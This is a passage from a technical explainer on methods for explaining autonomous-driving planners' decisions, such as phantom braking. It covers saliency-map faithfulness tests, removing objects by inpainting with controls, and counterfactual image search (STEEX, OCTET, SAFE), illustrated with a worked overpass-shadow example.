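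One answer is to retrain the model, as in the ROAR test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ROAR removes the supposedly important pixels from all the training images, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new model has been trained on images with missing pixels, a drop is better evidence that those pixels carried information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts ROAR among the more defensible tests but notes that every measurement requires a full retraining, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ranking methods by their ROAR scores alone can mislead. A more basic objection for a road event is that ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that braked.

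The alternative is to fill the hole with something realistic. A later test called ROAD does this instead of retraining. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) recounts that ROAD's developers had found that the shape of the hole can itself reveal what was there. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) mentions two other ways to keep the image realistic: copying pixels from a matching picture or generating a new background. For driving scenes, filling the hole realistically means removing an object and leaving a plausible scene.

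The two tests also rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts far from it. It also observes that sharp maps do better at deletion and diffuse ones at insertion. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) compared many methods on image classifiers. On one network, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score of all (0.039) and the worst insertion score (0.098), while RISE scored 0.103 on deletion and 0.431 on insertion. An analyst could therefore make either method look better by reporting only one test.

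Zhang and McMillan also built maps by optimising the insertion score directly. These maps got the highest insertion scores in the study, but when the researchers applied the same procedure to an all-black picture, they could get the networks to classify it as any category they chose in 93% to 100% of cases. The high scores could therefore come from patterns that the masking itself created. These experiments all used image classifiers, and nobody knows how easily the same thing happens with a planner.

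### Attribution for a planner with six cameras

The study by Yang and colleagues, from May 2026, extends perturbation to modern planners that combine six camera views and output a path. It first divides every view into superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and pools the patches from all six cameras into one set V. The method then looks for an ordered list of patches that explains the path. It scores any selection S in two ways:

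- Sufficiency: F_suf(S) = −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖₂, where ŷ(S) is the path the planner produces when only S is visible.
- Necessity: F_nec(S) = ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖₂, where ŷ(V∖S) is the path it produces when S is hidden.

The total is F(S) = λ_suf F_suf(S) + λ_nec F_nec(S), where the λs weight the two parts. If both λs are 1, and the path is 0.5 metres off with only S visible and 3 metres off with S hidden, the total is −0.5 + 3 = 2.5. The researchers combine the two parts because each can mislead on its own. A selection may reproduce the path and still be redundant, and hiding almost any large area may disturb the planner, whether or not the area was informative.

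The best list has the highest total of F over all its beginnings (the first patch, the first two, and so on), which favours putting the most important patches first. Checking every list would take far too long, so the method builds one greedily, always adding whatever raises F the most. To save time, it first ranks groups of neighbouring patches, then ranks the patches within each group with all higher-ranked groups already selected. Each patch's value on the map is the amount by which it raises F.

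Yang and colleagues tested three published planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They compared their maps on 1,000 samples with those from RISE and from EAGLE, a slower greedy search over single patches.

| | RISE | Coarse-to-fine search | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD, insertion (higher is better) | 0.652 | 0.769 | 0.813 |
| BridgeAD, deletion (lower is better) | 0.424 | 0.210 | 0.151 |
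| UniAD, insertion | 0.735 | 0.776 | 0.876 |
| UniAD, deletion | 0.340 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| GenAD, insertion | 0.594 | 0.778 | 0.836 |
| GenAD, deletion | 0.252 | 0.109 | 0.082 |

The new method took about 3 to 21 minutes per sample depending on the planner, slightly less than RISE and a fifth to a quarter of the time EAGLE took. The researchers describe its accuracy as much closer to EAGLE's than to RISE's, which holds for most of the table but not for insertion on UniAD, where it is closer to RISE's.

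The design of the comparison also favours the two search methods. They optimise sufficiency and necessity, which are closely related to the insertion and deletion scores used to test them, and all three methods hide patches in the same way. The searches should therefore score well. The all-black pictures of Zhang and McMillan show that such a success can mean little. The scores establish that the marked patches control the path when other patches are missing, but they are weaker evidence of what the planner used in the intact scene.

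Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the shape of a map can be used to predict a bad plan. They suspected that a planner relying on very little of the scene would be fragile. They summarised each map by its entropy, how widely it spreads within each camera view, and how unequally it is divided among the cameras. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, where p is each pixel's share of the map, and a low H means a concentrated map. They used these statistics to predict the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and whether the planned path would overlap a labelled obstacle. No car carried out these plans, so a "collision" here means an overlap on a recording.

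The combined statistics had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with path error (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For collisions, the AUROC was about 0.77 on all three planners, so a randomly chosen sample with a collision got a higher predicted risk than one without a collision about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results hardly changed on scenes not used to fit the prediction. Simple descriptions of the scene, such as the number of visible objects, reached only 0.55 to 0.64. With maps from RISE, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.73, so the signal does not depend entirely on one way of making maps.

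The map statistics predict path error, but only modestly. When the researchers flagged the riskiest tenth of the new samples, they caught about 40% of the tenth with the largest path errors. On UniAD, the car's current speed alone had a correlation of 0.40 with path error, higher than all three map statistics together, although combining them with speed and other scene measurements raised the correlation to 0.48. Yang and colleagues caution that the relationship holds across many samples but is not guaranteed for any single one. The statistics could help a company choose which of thousands of recordings to examine, but an investigator could not use them to determine why a particular car braked.

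### Reading the map of the overpass case

In the overpass case, the map gives the shadow 55% of the credit for the brake score, the lorry 30% and the rest of the image 15%. A different method, baseline or output could give different shares. The result is a good reason to test the shadow first and the lorry second, but not to rule out the lorry.

If the map comes from Integrated Gradients, the 55% is the shadow's share of the difference between the image's score and that of a baseline image. It is not the probability that the shadow caused the braking, nor does it predict what would happen without the shadow. Suppose the image scores 0.90 and the baseline 0.10. The difference of 0.80 is then divided into 0.44 for the shadow, 0.24 for the lorry and 0.12 for the rest. Subtracting each contribution from 0.90 suggests that the score would be 0.46 without the shadow, so the car would drive on,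 and 0.66 without the lorry, so it would still brake. This subtraction is valid only if the contributions add up independently, and in a neural network they often do not.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two attribution methods divide the credit differently. The output is the smaller of two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and both have a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁. A method based on the Shapley value from economics gives each input half, because it averages over every order in which the inputs could change from their baseline to their actual values. They call the choice between the two somewhat subjective. But setting x₂ to zero would bring the output to zero, so an input that gets no credit can still be a necessary cause. If the planner brakes only when a shadow and a parked lorry appear together, removing the lorry could stop the braking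 even though it has the smaller share of the credit. If either one is enough to trigger braking, the car would still brake with only the shadow removed.

Percentages can also hide whether a region raised or lowered the score. Integrated Gradients assigns negative values to pixels that lowered it, and a map of absolute values includes these too. Part of the lorry's 30% might then come from pixels that made braking less likely, for example because they show the lorry clearly on the shoulder. The analyst should check the signed values before attributing the braking to the lorry.

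Shares add up to 100% for every image, including those in which the car does not brake. It therefore helps to compare this map with one for a frame from one second earlier, when the car was 20 metres further back and the score was still low. If the shadow already had 55% in that frame, its large share is a general feature of how the planner handles this scene and is little evidence of what pushed the score above 0.50. If its share rose together with the score, the shadow is more likely to be the cause, although the lorry also grew larger in the image during that second.

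## Removing an object and running the system again

A saliency map narrows the search to a few suspect regions. The direct way to test one is to remove the object there from the recording and run the planner again. Covering the object with a black patch has the same problem as the deletion test, because a network may respond to the patch itself, as the image classifiers in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) seemed to do. Researchers who study driving models therefore often fill the hole with plausible background, so the edited frame looks like a photograph of the same road without the object.

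### The removal procedure

1. Name the suspected object. The suspicion can come from a saliency map, from a person watching the video or, with a driving VLA, from the model's own text.
2. Mark the object's outline, called a mask, in every frame and every camera view the software uses.
3. Fill the masked area with background, using an image-editing network. This step is known as inpainting.
4. Remove the object's shadow, its reflections and any glare from its lights, which usually lie outside the outline.
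5. Inspect the edited frames, and discard the test if the object is still recognisable or the edit has left visible damage.
6. Run the same software on the edited frames with all other inputs fixed, including the car's speed, the route instruction and the random seed (the number that determines the software's random choices).
7. Compare the new path or brake score with the original one.

Many planners combine several frames and cameras, so leaving the object in a single frame can invalidate the test. If the car also uses radar or lidar, the analyst has to delete the object from that data too.

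The fourth step was long the weak point because most editing tools changed only the area inside the mask. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built ObjectClear to solve this, and describe it in *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention*. They photographed scenes with a fixed camera before and after removing an object, which gave them 2,715 pairs of training images, and added 10,000 composite pairs. The difference between the images in a pair shows every pixel the object affected, including its shadow and reflection. From these pairs, the network learned to find the affected pixels when given only the object's outline. It then copies the original image back everywhere else, which keeps the rest of the scene almost unchanged.

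### Measuring how far the path moved

Two measures are common for comparing the planned paths. If wₜ is the planned position at step t in the original run, wₜ′ is the position at the same step after the edit, and the path has T steps, then

Average displacement error: ADE = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖wₜ′ − wₜ‖

Final displacement error: FDE = ‖w_T′ − w_T‖

ADE is the average distance between the two paths, and FDE is the distance between their end points. They are called errors because researchers normally use them to compare a predicted path with the path a car took. In a removal test, both paths come from the same model, so ADE and FDE measure how much the path changed when the object was removed, and even a large value doesn't show which path is better.

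Suppose two paths start at 20 m/s, and one brakes at 4 m/s² while the other holds its speed. After t seconds they are 2t² metres apart, or 0.5, 2 and 4.5 metres after 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. Over those three points, the average displacement error (ADE) is about 2.3 metres and the final displacement error (FDE) is 4.5 metres. Neither number shows which path is slower, so for a braking event the analyst should also compare the planned speeds.

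### Finding what made a human driver stop

In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) used removal to identify which road user made a human driver stop or swerve. Their data came from Honda's 104 hours of recorded everyday driving, labeled with what drivers did and why. They trained a network to predict "Go" or "Stop" from about one second of video, with swerving counted as "Stop". For each stop, they removed the detected vehicles and pedestrians one at a time and picked the object whose removal gave the highest "Go" score.

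They compared this with a random choice and with their own version of Kim and Canny's filter, which blacks out high-attention regions one at a time. The table shows mean accuracy as a percentage.

| Reason for stopping or swerving | Test frames | Random choice | Attention and blackout | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 311 | 15.1 | 41.9 | 43.0 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 84 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 27.0 |
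| Parked vehicle | 136 | 6.4 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| Congestion | 99 | 5.5 | 62.7 | 81.0 |

These figures partly measure how precisely the software drew its boxes. A choice counted as correct only if its box overlapped the labelled one by a minimum amount, and the mean covers ten minimums from 50% to 95%. At the 50% minimum, the removal method scored 49.2% for crossing vehicles, 35.7% for pedestrians, 47.1% for parked vehicles and 92.9% for congestion. In every category except congestion, it failed to identify the labelled object more than half the time.

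Some of these failures may not be caused by the removal step. Removal finds what influenced the network, which may have predicted "Stop" for a different reason than the human's reason recorded in the labels. Agreement with human labels is therefore a poor measure of success when explaining phantom braking.

One scene exposed a fault in the removal step. A group of pedestrians was crossing, and the driver would have had to stop even if any one of them had been absent. Removing one pedestrian should therefore have changed little, yet the method gave all of them high scores. Li and colleagues had made the network's layers skip the masked pixels instead of painting in background, and they suspected that this also weakened the signal from people next to the masked area. When they painted each pedestrian out of the image and left the layers unchanged, the scores fell.

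### Removing the objects that driving models name

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, applied the full procedure to three driving VLAs: Alpamayo-1.5, Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA. They wanted to know whether a model's text and path both respond when an object named in the text disappears. (They also edited the text directly, in a separate experiment.)

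The researchers extracted the key object from what each model had written about a scene, keeping only phrases that referred to a single removable thing. A text-prompted detector located the object in the first frame where it was visible. A segmentation model turned the detector's box into an outline, and a video segmentation model followed that outline through the remaining frames. They repeated this for every camera that showed the object, then checked the outlines and corrected them by hand.

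Five people rated samples from three candidate removal tools on a scale of one to five. They first judged the realism of each edited frame by itself, then compared it with the original.

| Average rating | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall realism | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Removal of the object | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Removal of shadows, glare and other effects | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
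| Preservation of the rest of the scene | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |
| Mean | 3.40 | 3.65 | 4.61 |

They chose ObjectClear and inspected its output again. They excluded a scene if the object was still visible, if something left in the image revealed its presence, or if the edit left a substantial flaw. The masks they used covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The numbers differ because each model mentions different objects and receives a different set of frames.

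None of the models' new texts described the removed object as present or relevant. The planned paths were less consistent. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the edited images, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its planned path stayed roughly the same.

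Manalu and colleagues found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs and give no rate for them, so the experiment shows that text and path can disagree but not how often. It also tested only objects named in the models' text, so it would have missed any object that influenced the path but was not mentioned. An investigator should therefore use the saliency map as well as the text to choose which objects to test.

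### How a flawed edit gives a false answer

One of the exclusion rules covers edits that erase a car but leave the red glow of its taillights on the wet road. If a planner that braked for the car still brakes after such an edit, the analyst may conclude that the car was irrelevant, although the planner may be braking because the glow still indicates a car. A VLA that continues to mention the car would likewise seem to be ignoring the image when it is responding to the glow.

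Zhao and colleagues found that general inpainting tools often generate a new object where the old one was, and a planner might brake for that one instead. In a recording, a tool that edits each frame separately may also fill the gap a little differently each time. Wu, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *EffectLearner* that even dedicated video tools often miss the object in some frames, leave traces of it or produce flicker. A planner that compares frames could register the flicker as movement.

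High ratings from people reduce these risks but do not rule them out, since a network may react to irregularities that no person would notice. An analyst can check for this by repeating the removal with a tool that works differently. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of how people and models describe pictures, did this for 1,306 edited scenes. Its main finding held with the second tool, although some of the new images had visible flaws. If the two tools produce different results for a braking event, the analyst can't yet attribute the change to the missing object.

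### Controls

The basic control is to edit an irrelevant region of the same size, such as a stretch of empty verge, and run the planner again. The sizes should match because a larger edit replaces more of the image. *What Do They See?* removed 3,062 objects, one at a time, from 210 street scenes and measured how far the path planned by a VLA called Alpamayo 1 moved. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second most influential covered 13,932. Large objects are often close to the car, so it may be right for them to affect the path more, but the same pattern would appear if large edits disturbed the planner regardless of what they removed. Manalu and colleagues describe no control edit of this kind. This omission hardly affects the truck example, where the path did not change, but it would weaken a claim that removing an object had changed a path.

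The control region should contain no road users, because a planner may respond even to road users that should not matter. For *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues had five people label every road user that might influence the driver in each of many Waymo recordings. The researchers then deleted all the others and ran several models again to predict the car's path. The models' prediction errors changed by 0.07 to 0.23 metres on average, or 25% to 38% of their original size. Poor inpainting cannot explain these changes, because the models took lists of road users as input instead of images.

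In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that keeps an internal entry for each object it detects. They blanked one entry at a time, which also avoids editing pixels. On average, objects that could physically affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as far as objects that could not. In single frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as far as a real cause did. Such an object would be a leading candidate for the cause in an investigation of phantom braking.

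Repeating the test over several random seeds shows how much the path varies from randomness alone. *What Do They See?* used three seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept exactly the same rank in their scene. Of the objects that ranked in the top three, 39.7% stayed there. The model received only one still image, from the front camera, which may have made the rankings less stable. Even so, a ranking from a single run is weak evidence that a particular object caused the car to brake or swerve.

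An analyst can turn this variation into a threshold. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, studied PlanT 2.0, a planner that reads a list of objects and whose plan shifts slightly when the list is in a different order. They measured these shifts and found that 99% were no larger than 2.0 m/s in planned speed and 1.5 metres in ADE. They then defined the relevance of object o as

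Rₒ = max(Δvₒ / 2.0, ADEₒ / 1.5)

where Δvₒ is the change in planned speed when the object disappears. An object counts as relevant if Rₒ is greater than 1. If a removal changes the speed by 3 m/s and the path by 0.6 metres, the two ratios are 1.5 and 0.4, so the object is relevant because of its effect on speed. The thresholds apply only to PlanT 2.0, and an analyst would have to measure new ones for any other planner.

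The last control is to blank all the cameras, which shows how much the planner depends on images. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a planner called VAD made almost equally accurate plans when given blank images, because it relied mainly on the car's own speed. With such a planner, removing an object could have little effect because the images as a whole have little effect, and it would be a mistake to look for a different object.

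When Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras, the path moved by an average of 2.58 metres for AutoVLA, 3.24 for Alpamayo-R1 and 3.28 for Alpamayo-1.5. If removing an object moved AutoVLA's path by 0.5 metres, that would be about a fifth of its 2.58-metre average. These averages give a sense of scale but not an upper limit, because a planner might react more strongly to one missing object than to blank images.

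### When either of two objects is enough

Removing objects one at a time fails when two of them have the same effect. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two other vehicles approach. If the analyst removes either vehicle, the car still waits for the other, so both appear irrelevant. Roelofs and colleagues make the same point with two pedestrians blocking a car's path, and Li and colleagues use the example of a driver who has stopped behind another car at a red light.

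Lusvarghi and colleagues solve the problem by starting from an empty road and adding one object at a time, which shows that each of the two vehicles is enough to make the car wait. But if a planner brakes only when two objects appear together, adding either one to an empty road changes nothing, and both again look irrelevant.

The problem may also affect the comparison by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, who removed one object at a time to judge whether PlanT 2.0's attention weights identify the objects that matter. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, the weights did well on straight single-lane roads and worse on multi-lane roads and at junctions. Several vehicles are also likely to block the same manoeuvre at junctions. Some of the objects that seemed to have wrongly received high attention weights could therefore have been real causes that single removal failed to detect.

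If there are two suspected objects, the analyst can avoid both weaknesses by running all four combinations: both present, each one alone, and neither. Each additional object doubles the number of runs, so ten would need 1,024. The analyst can start with fewer runs by removing all the suspected objects at once. If the car still brakes, the cause probably lies elsewhere. If it drives on, the analyst can put the objects back singly and in pairs to see which ones make it brake again.

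### The four runs of the overpass case

In the overpass case, the analyst edits the shadow and the lorry out of the recording, first separately and then together.

| Version of the scene | Brake score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | The car brakes |
| Without the shadow | 0.86 | The car brakes |
| Without the lorry | 0.84 | The car brakes |
| Without both | 0.12 | The car holds its speed |

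Removing the shadow lowers the score by 0.04, and removing the lorry lowers it by 0.06. An analyst who tested the objects only one at a time would have ruled out both and looked for another cause. Removing them together lowers the score by 0.78, far more than the 0.10 sum of the separate effects. In this scene, either object alone is enough to make the planner brake, so the braking stops only when both are removed.

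The runs also show that the prediction from the saliency map was wrong. Subtracting each region's share predicted a score of 0.46 without the shadow and 0.66 without the lorry, so removing the shadow should have prevented the braking. The actual scores are 0.86 without the shadow and 0.84 without the lorry, because either object alone is enough to keep the score high.

The double removal needs its own control because it changes more of the image than either single edit. The analyst could erase two empty patches of roadside with the same total area. If the score stays close to 0.90, editing alone probably didn't cause the fall to 0.12. The drops of 0.04 and 0.06 may be no larger than those from the control edits, and if so, they don't show that the lorry matters more than the shadow.

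Removal tools normally take away an object together with its shadow, but this test requires removing the bridge's shadow and leaving the bridge. The planner's training data may never have included a bridge in full sun without a shadow. The lorry has a shadow too, and if it overlaps the bridge's, a tool may not be able to separate them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that when shadows overlap, ObjectClear sometimes leaves the target's shadow in place or erases a neighbouring object's. If it erased the bridge's shadow along with the lorry, the score could fall to about 0.12, and an analyst who believed the test had removed only the lorry would attribute the braking to it, although the shadow could also have been a cause.

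## Searching for the smallest scene change that flips the decision

Removing an object from a scene only tests a cause that the analyst already suspects. An analyst who removes vehicles and pedestrians one by one will not discover that the car braked because of the colour of a light, a patch of road texture or a reflection in a window. Instead, the analyst can specify the decision the model should have made and have a program search for the smallest realistic change to the image that produces that decision.

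### The optimisation

Let x₀ be the recorded image, x an edited version, M the decision model and y the decision the analyst wants. The program looks for the x that minimises

L_decision(M(x), y) + λ · L_dist(x₀, x)

The decision loss, L_decision, is high while the model still makes its original decision and falls as the output approaches y. For a model that outputs probabilities, it is usually the negative logarithm of y's probability, which is 2.30 at a probability of 10%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.05 at 95%. The distance, L_dist, grows as the edited image becomes less like the original, and the weight λ sets how much that distance counts. If λ is too high, the image hardly changes and the decision stays the same, while if λ is too low, the decision flips but the image is changed more than necessary.

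The program starts from the original image, calculates which small change would reduce the sum fastest, makes that change and repeats. This requires the decision model's gradients, so the analyst needs access to the network, not just its outputs.

### Why a search over pixels fails

If the program can change pixels freely, it tends to find a change that flips the decision without explaining it. Suppose a model stops the car when its stop score is above 0, and an image scores 1.5. A colour image of 512 by 256 pixels holds 393,216 values. Suppose also that moving any single value across its full range would change the score by only 0.001. Shifting every value by 1/255 of that range, in whichever direction lowers the score, would reduce the score by 393,216 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 1.54. The model would then drive on, even though nobody could see the difference between the two images.

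Such a change is an adversarial perturbation. It solves the same equation as a counterfactual explanation, often with a smaller distance from the original image. It is useful for showing that the model is fragile around this image, but an engineer can't learn from it what on the road mattered.

The usual remedy is to search the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels. A generator G is a network that turns a fairly short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a realistic image. If z₀ is the code that reproduces the recorded image, the program minimises

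L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ · L_dist(z₀, z)

Changing z can turn a light green or repaint a car, but it can't easily add invisible noise, because the generator has learned to produce images like the photographs in its training data. The choice of generator therefore determines which changes the search can make.

### STEEX: repainting a fixed scene

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, applied this idea to street scenes, at a time when most such methods worked only on simple images such as small face portraits. Their method has four steps:

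1. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car, truck or tree. This gives the layout of the scene.
2. An encoder describes the appearance of each class with one style code.
3. The generator rebuilds the image from the layout and the codes.
4. The program adjusts the codes in 100 small steps to bring about the other decision, while the layout stays fixed. The distance is the sum of the squared changes in the codes.

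The decision model was a classifier that takes a single image and outputs either "move forward" or "stop or slow down". Jacob and colleagues also explained four face classifiers. On all five, more than 99.5% of the edited images got the opposite decision. That figure is weak evidence of the explanations' quality, because the researchers had set λ to the highest value that still flipped more than 99.5% of the training images.

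The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures realism by comparing the statistics of two sets of images, and is lower when they are more alike. On driving scenes, STEEX scored 58.8, against 141.6 for an earlier method called Progressive Exaggeration. Another earlier method, DiVE, produced almost uniformly grey pictures. STEEX scored 56.3 when it only rebuilt the images without trying to change the decision, so nearly all the remaining lack of realism came from the generator rather than the search.

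A test on faces gives better evidence that STEEX's edits depend on the model under study, and are not just plausible changes it would make for any model. The researchers trained three classifiers to judge whether a person is young, one using only the top of each training picture, one only the middle and one only the bottom. STEEX mainly changed hats and hair for the first classifier, noses, glasses and eyes for the second, and necks and clothing for the third.

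In one driving scene, the unrestricted search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead. To test whether both changes were necessary, the researchers repeated the search and allowed only the traffic light's code to change. The decision still flipped from "stop" to "move forward", even though a stopped car was blocking the way. A planner that responded the same way would drive into the back of a queue when the light turned green.

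Restricting the search to buildings showed that green gleams on facades could unexpectedly flip the decision to "move forward", and red gleams could flip it to "stop". The classifier had apparently learned to associate red and green patches with traffic lights wherever they appeared. Some other edits slightly altered the texture of the road, which may be another false cue.

These are individual examples, and the researchers don't report how often such results occur. The traffic-light result also needs a check, because rebuilding the image changes it slightly everywhere, including in regions the search must leave alone. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later found that STEEX's rebuilt images sometimes lose lane lines and brake lights. If the stopped car's brake lights had faded in the rebuilt image, that would have made it easier for the green light to flip the decision. Running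 the decision model on the rebuilt image before any edit, and comparing its score with the original photograph's, would show whether rebuilding alone had changed the score.

### OCTET: moving, adding and removing objects

STEEX can change a car's appearance but not its position, so it can't show that a model stopped because the car ahead was too close. Zemni and colleagues replaced the fixed layout with a generator that builds each scene from 40 "blobs". Each blob is an ellipse described by five numbers (two for its centre and one each for size, proportions and angle) and a style code for its appearance. Reducing a blob's size to zero or below removes the object, and enlarging an unused blob adds one.

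The generator isn't given labels for what each blob represents, so the researchers identified the blobs afterwards by deleting them and counting which pixels vanished. One blob usually represented a car in the middle of the picture, and another a car on the right.

Before the search can start, the program has to find the blobs that reproduce the recorded image, a step called inversion. An encoder makes a first guess, and an optimisation refines it until the rebuilt image looks like the original and gives the decision model similar features. Matching the features raised the share of rebuilt images that got the same decision as the original from 73.0% to 91.3%. In the other 8.7%, the decision had already changed before the search began, so any explanation built on those images would not explain the original decision. Inversion took 85% of the 28 seconds that OCTET needed per image.

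OCTET's edits showed that both the distance to the car ahead and its brake lights affected the decision to stop. In one scene, the model did not choose "stop" although the car in front seemed to be braking. When OCTET could change only that car, the model chose "stop" once the car was closer and its brake lights were clearer. When the researchers let OCTET add other cars instead, adding a second vehicle with its brake lights on also changed the decision to "stop", which they had not expected.

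The same equation can explain a perception program if L_decision measures something other than a choice between two actions. Zemni and colleagues took a network that marks the drivable part of the road, redrew its output by hand, and searched for an image that would produce the redrawn version. The results confirmed that the network marks a lane behind a broken white line as drivable but not one behind a double yellow line. An investigator could search in the same way for a change that would make a perception program mark an empty lane as clear.

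### What counts as small

OCTET also measures distance differently. STEEX adds up squared changes, while OCTET adds up their absolute values, known as the L1 distance. A small example shows why this matters. A classifier stops when its stop score is above 0, and the score is

1.5 + 2a + 0.5b

where a is the change in the style of the brake lights ahead and b is the change in that car's position. Both are 0 in the original scene, and the score must fall to 0.

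| Distance | Change in brake lights (a) | Change in position (b) |
|---|---|---|
| L1, \|a\| + \|b\| | −0.75 | 0 |
| Squared, a² + b² | −0.71 | −0.18 |

One unit of a moves the score four times as far as one unit of b. With the L1 distance, every unit of change adds the same amount to the distance, so the smallest change that flips the decision alters only a. With the squared distance, the first small change to each variable adds almost nothing and later ones add more, so the smallest change is spread over both variables in proportion to their effects. Zemni and colleagues chose L1 because an explanation is easier to read if it alters few objects. The advantage of the squared distance is that its result shows that position has some effect too.

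Both answers depend on the units. If one unit of b stood for ten times as much movement, its coefficient would be 5, and the smallest L1 change would be b = −0.3 with the lights unchanged. The same classifier's decision would then be explained by position instead of the lights. Image generators have no natural units. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that the style codes of different classes can have different scales, so a change in one cannot be compared directly with a change in another. An edit that alters the lights and leaves the road unchanged therefore does not prove that the lights mattered more.

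The weight λ also affects the result, because these programs minimise a weighted sum instead of stopping exactly where the decision flips. In the example, suppose the probability of stopping is 1 / (1 + e^−score). With the squared distance and λ = 0.3, the value used in STEEX, the minimum lies at a = −1.06 and b = −0.27. The score is then −0.76, and the edit is one and a half times as large as necessary. With any λ above about 0.71, the decision would not flip. A single λ for thousands of images has to be low enough to flip the decisions that are hardest to change, so it makes the other edits larger than necessary. An investigator with one event can raise λ step by step and keep the last edit that still flips the decision.

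### Testing whether the explanations help people

Zemni and colleagues ran a study with 40 volunteers familiar with deep learning to test whether people learn anything from the images, which success rates and realism scores do not measure. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a car can turn right, and deliberately biased it so that cars on the left of the road also influenced its answer.

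Every participant first studied 16 images with the classifier's decisions. Half of the participants also saw an OCTET counterfactual for each image. Everyone then predicted the classifier's decisions on 12 new images, with no explanations shown. The researchers had picked the images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a participant who only judged correctly whether a right turn was possible would score 50%.

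| | With counterfactuals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 |
| Correct predictions of the classifier's decision | 70% | 52.5% |
| Participants who noticed the flaw | 65% | 0% |

The difference in predictions is about two more correct answers out of 12. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the counterfactuals had no effect (p = 0.0028). The result for the flaw is more striking, although the measure was crude. Participants described the classifier's behaviour in their own words, and the researchers counted those who used the word "left".

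The comparison group saw no explanations, so the study does not show that counterfactuals work better than saliency maps. Seven of the 20 people who saw the counterfactuals still missed the flaw, so an investigation should not depend on one person looking through edited images. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) presents a later method, GIFT, that uses language models to collect the changes from many counterfactuals and then tests the suspected causes with new edits. Zablocki reports a 100% detection rate for the same flaw.

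### SAFE: letting a saliency map steer the edit

An analyst who restricts a search to one class or object may overlook a smaller change somewhere else. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, make this objection to STEEX and OCTET, and use a saliency map to choose the region instead. The map comes from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the decision model's gradients to highlight the regions behind a particular output. A generator receives the image, the map and the desired decision, and produces the edited image. During training, it pays a penalty for changes outside the highlighted regions:

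‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − s)‖₁

Here x − x′ is the change at each pixel, s is the pixel's saliency between 0 and 1, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A change of 0.2 counts as 0.02 where the saliency is 0.9, and as 0.18 where it is 0.1.

SAFE flipped the decision in 93.8% of driving images. Two general image-translation networks without the saliency penalty flipped it in 56.4% and 55.1%. Samadi and colleagues also report a much better FID than STEEX and OCTET (28.5 against 61.4 and 55.0), but this comparison is weak because they took the other two scores from the original publications, and their own tests used images at half the resolution and a different decision network.

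The edits are easy to understand but not always small. In one scene, SAFE faded out a pedestrian and a vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. The researchers infer that the car should proceed when the junction is clear and the light is green. But the model may not have needed all three changes, and only testing each one separately would show which mattered.

SAFE also depends on the saliency map being right. If Grad-CAM fails to highlight the gleam on a facade, the penalty makes the generator less likely to change it, and the explanation will be based on something else. Because the map guides the edit, agreement between the two doesn't independently confirm either. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation, since it also chooses the region with a saliency method, although it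 uses a newer kind of generator to make the edit.

### Diffusion models and the reconstruction problem

Diffusion models, the newer kind, generate images by removing noise step by step. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses one as a filter. Its method, ACE, searches the pixels directly, as an adversarial attack does, but adds a little noise to each image and uses the diffusion model to remove it before the image reaches the decision model. This also removes the fine patterns that an attack relies on, so the search can succeed only by making changes that are large and natural enough to remain after filtering.

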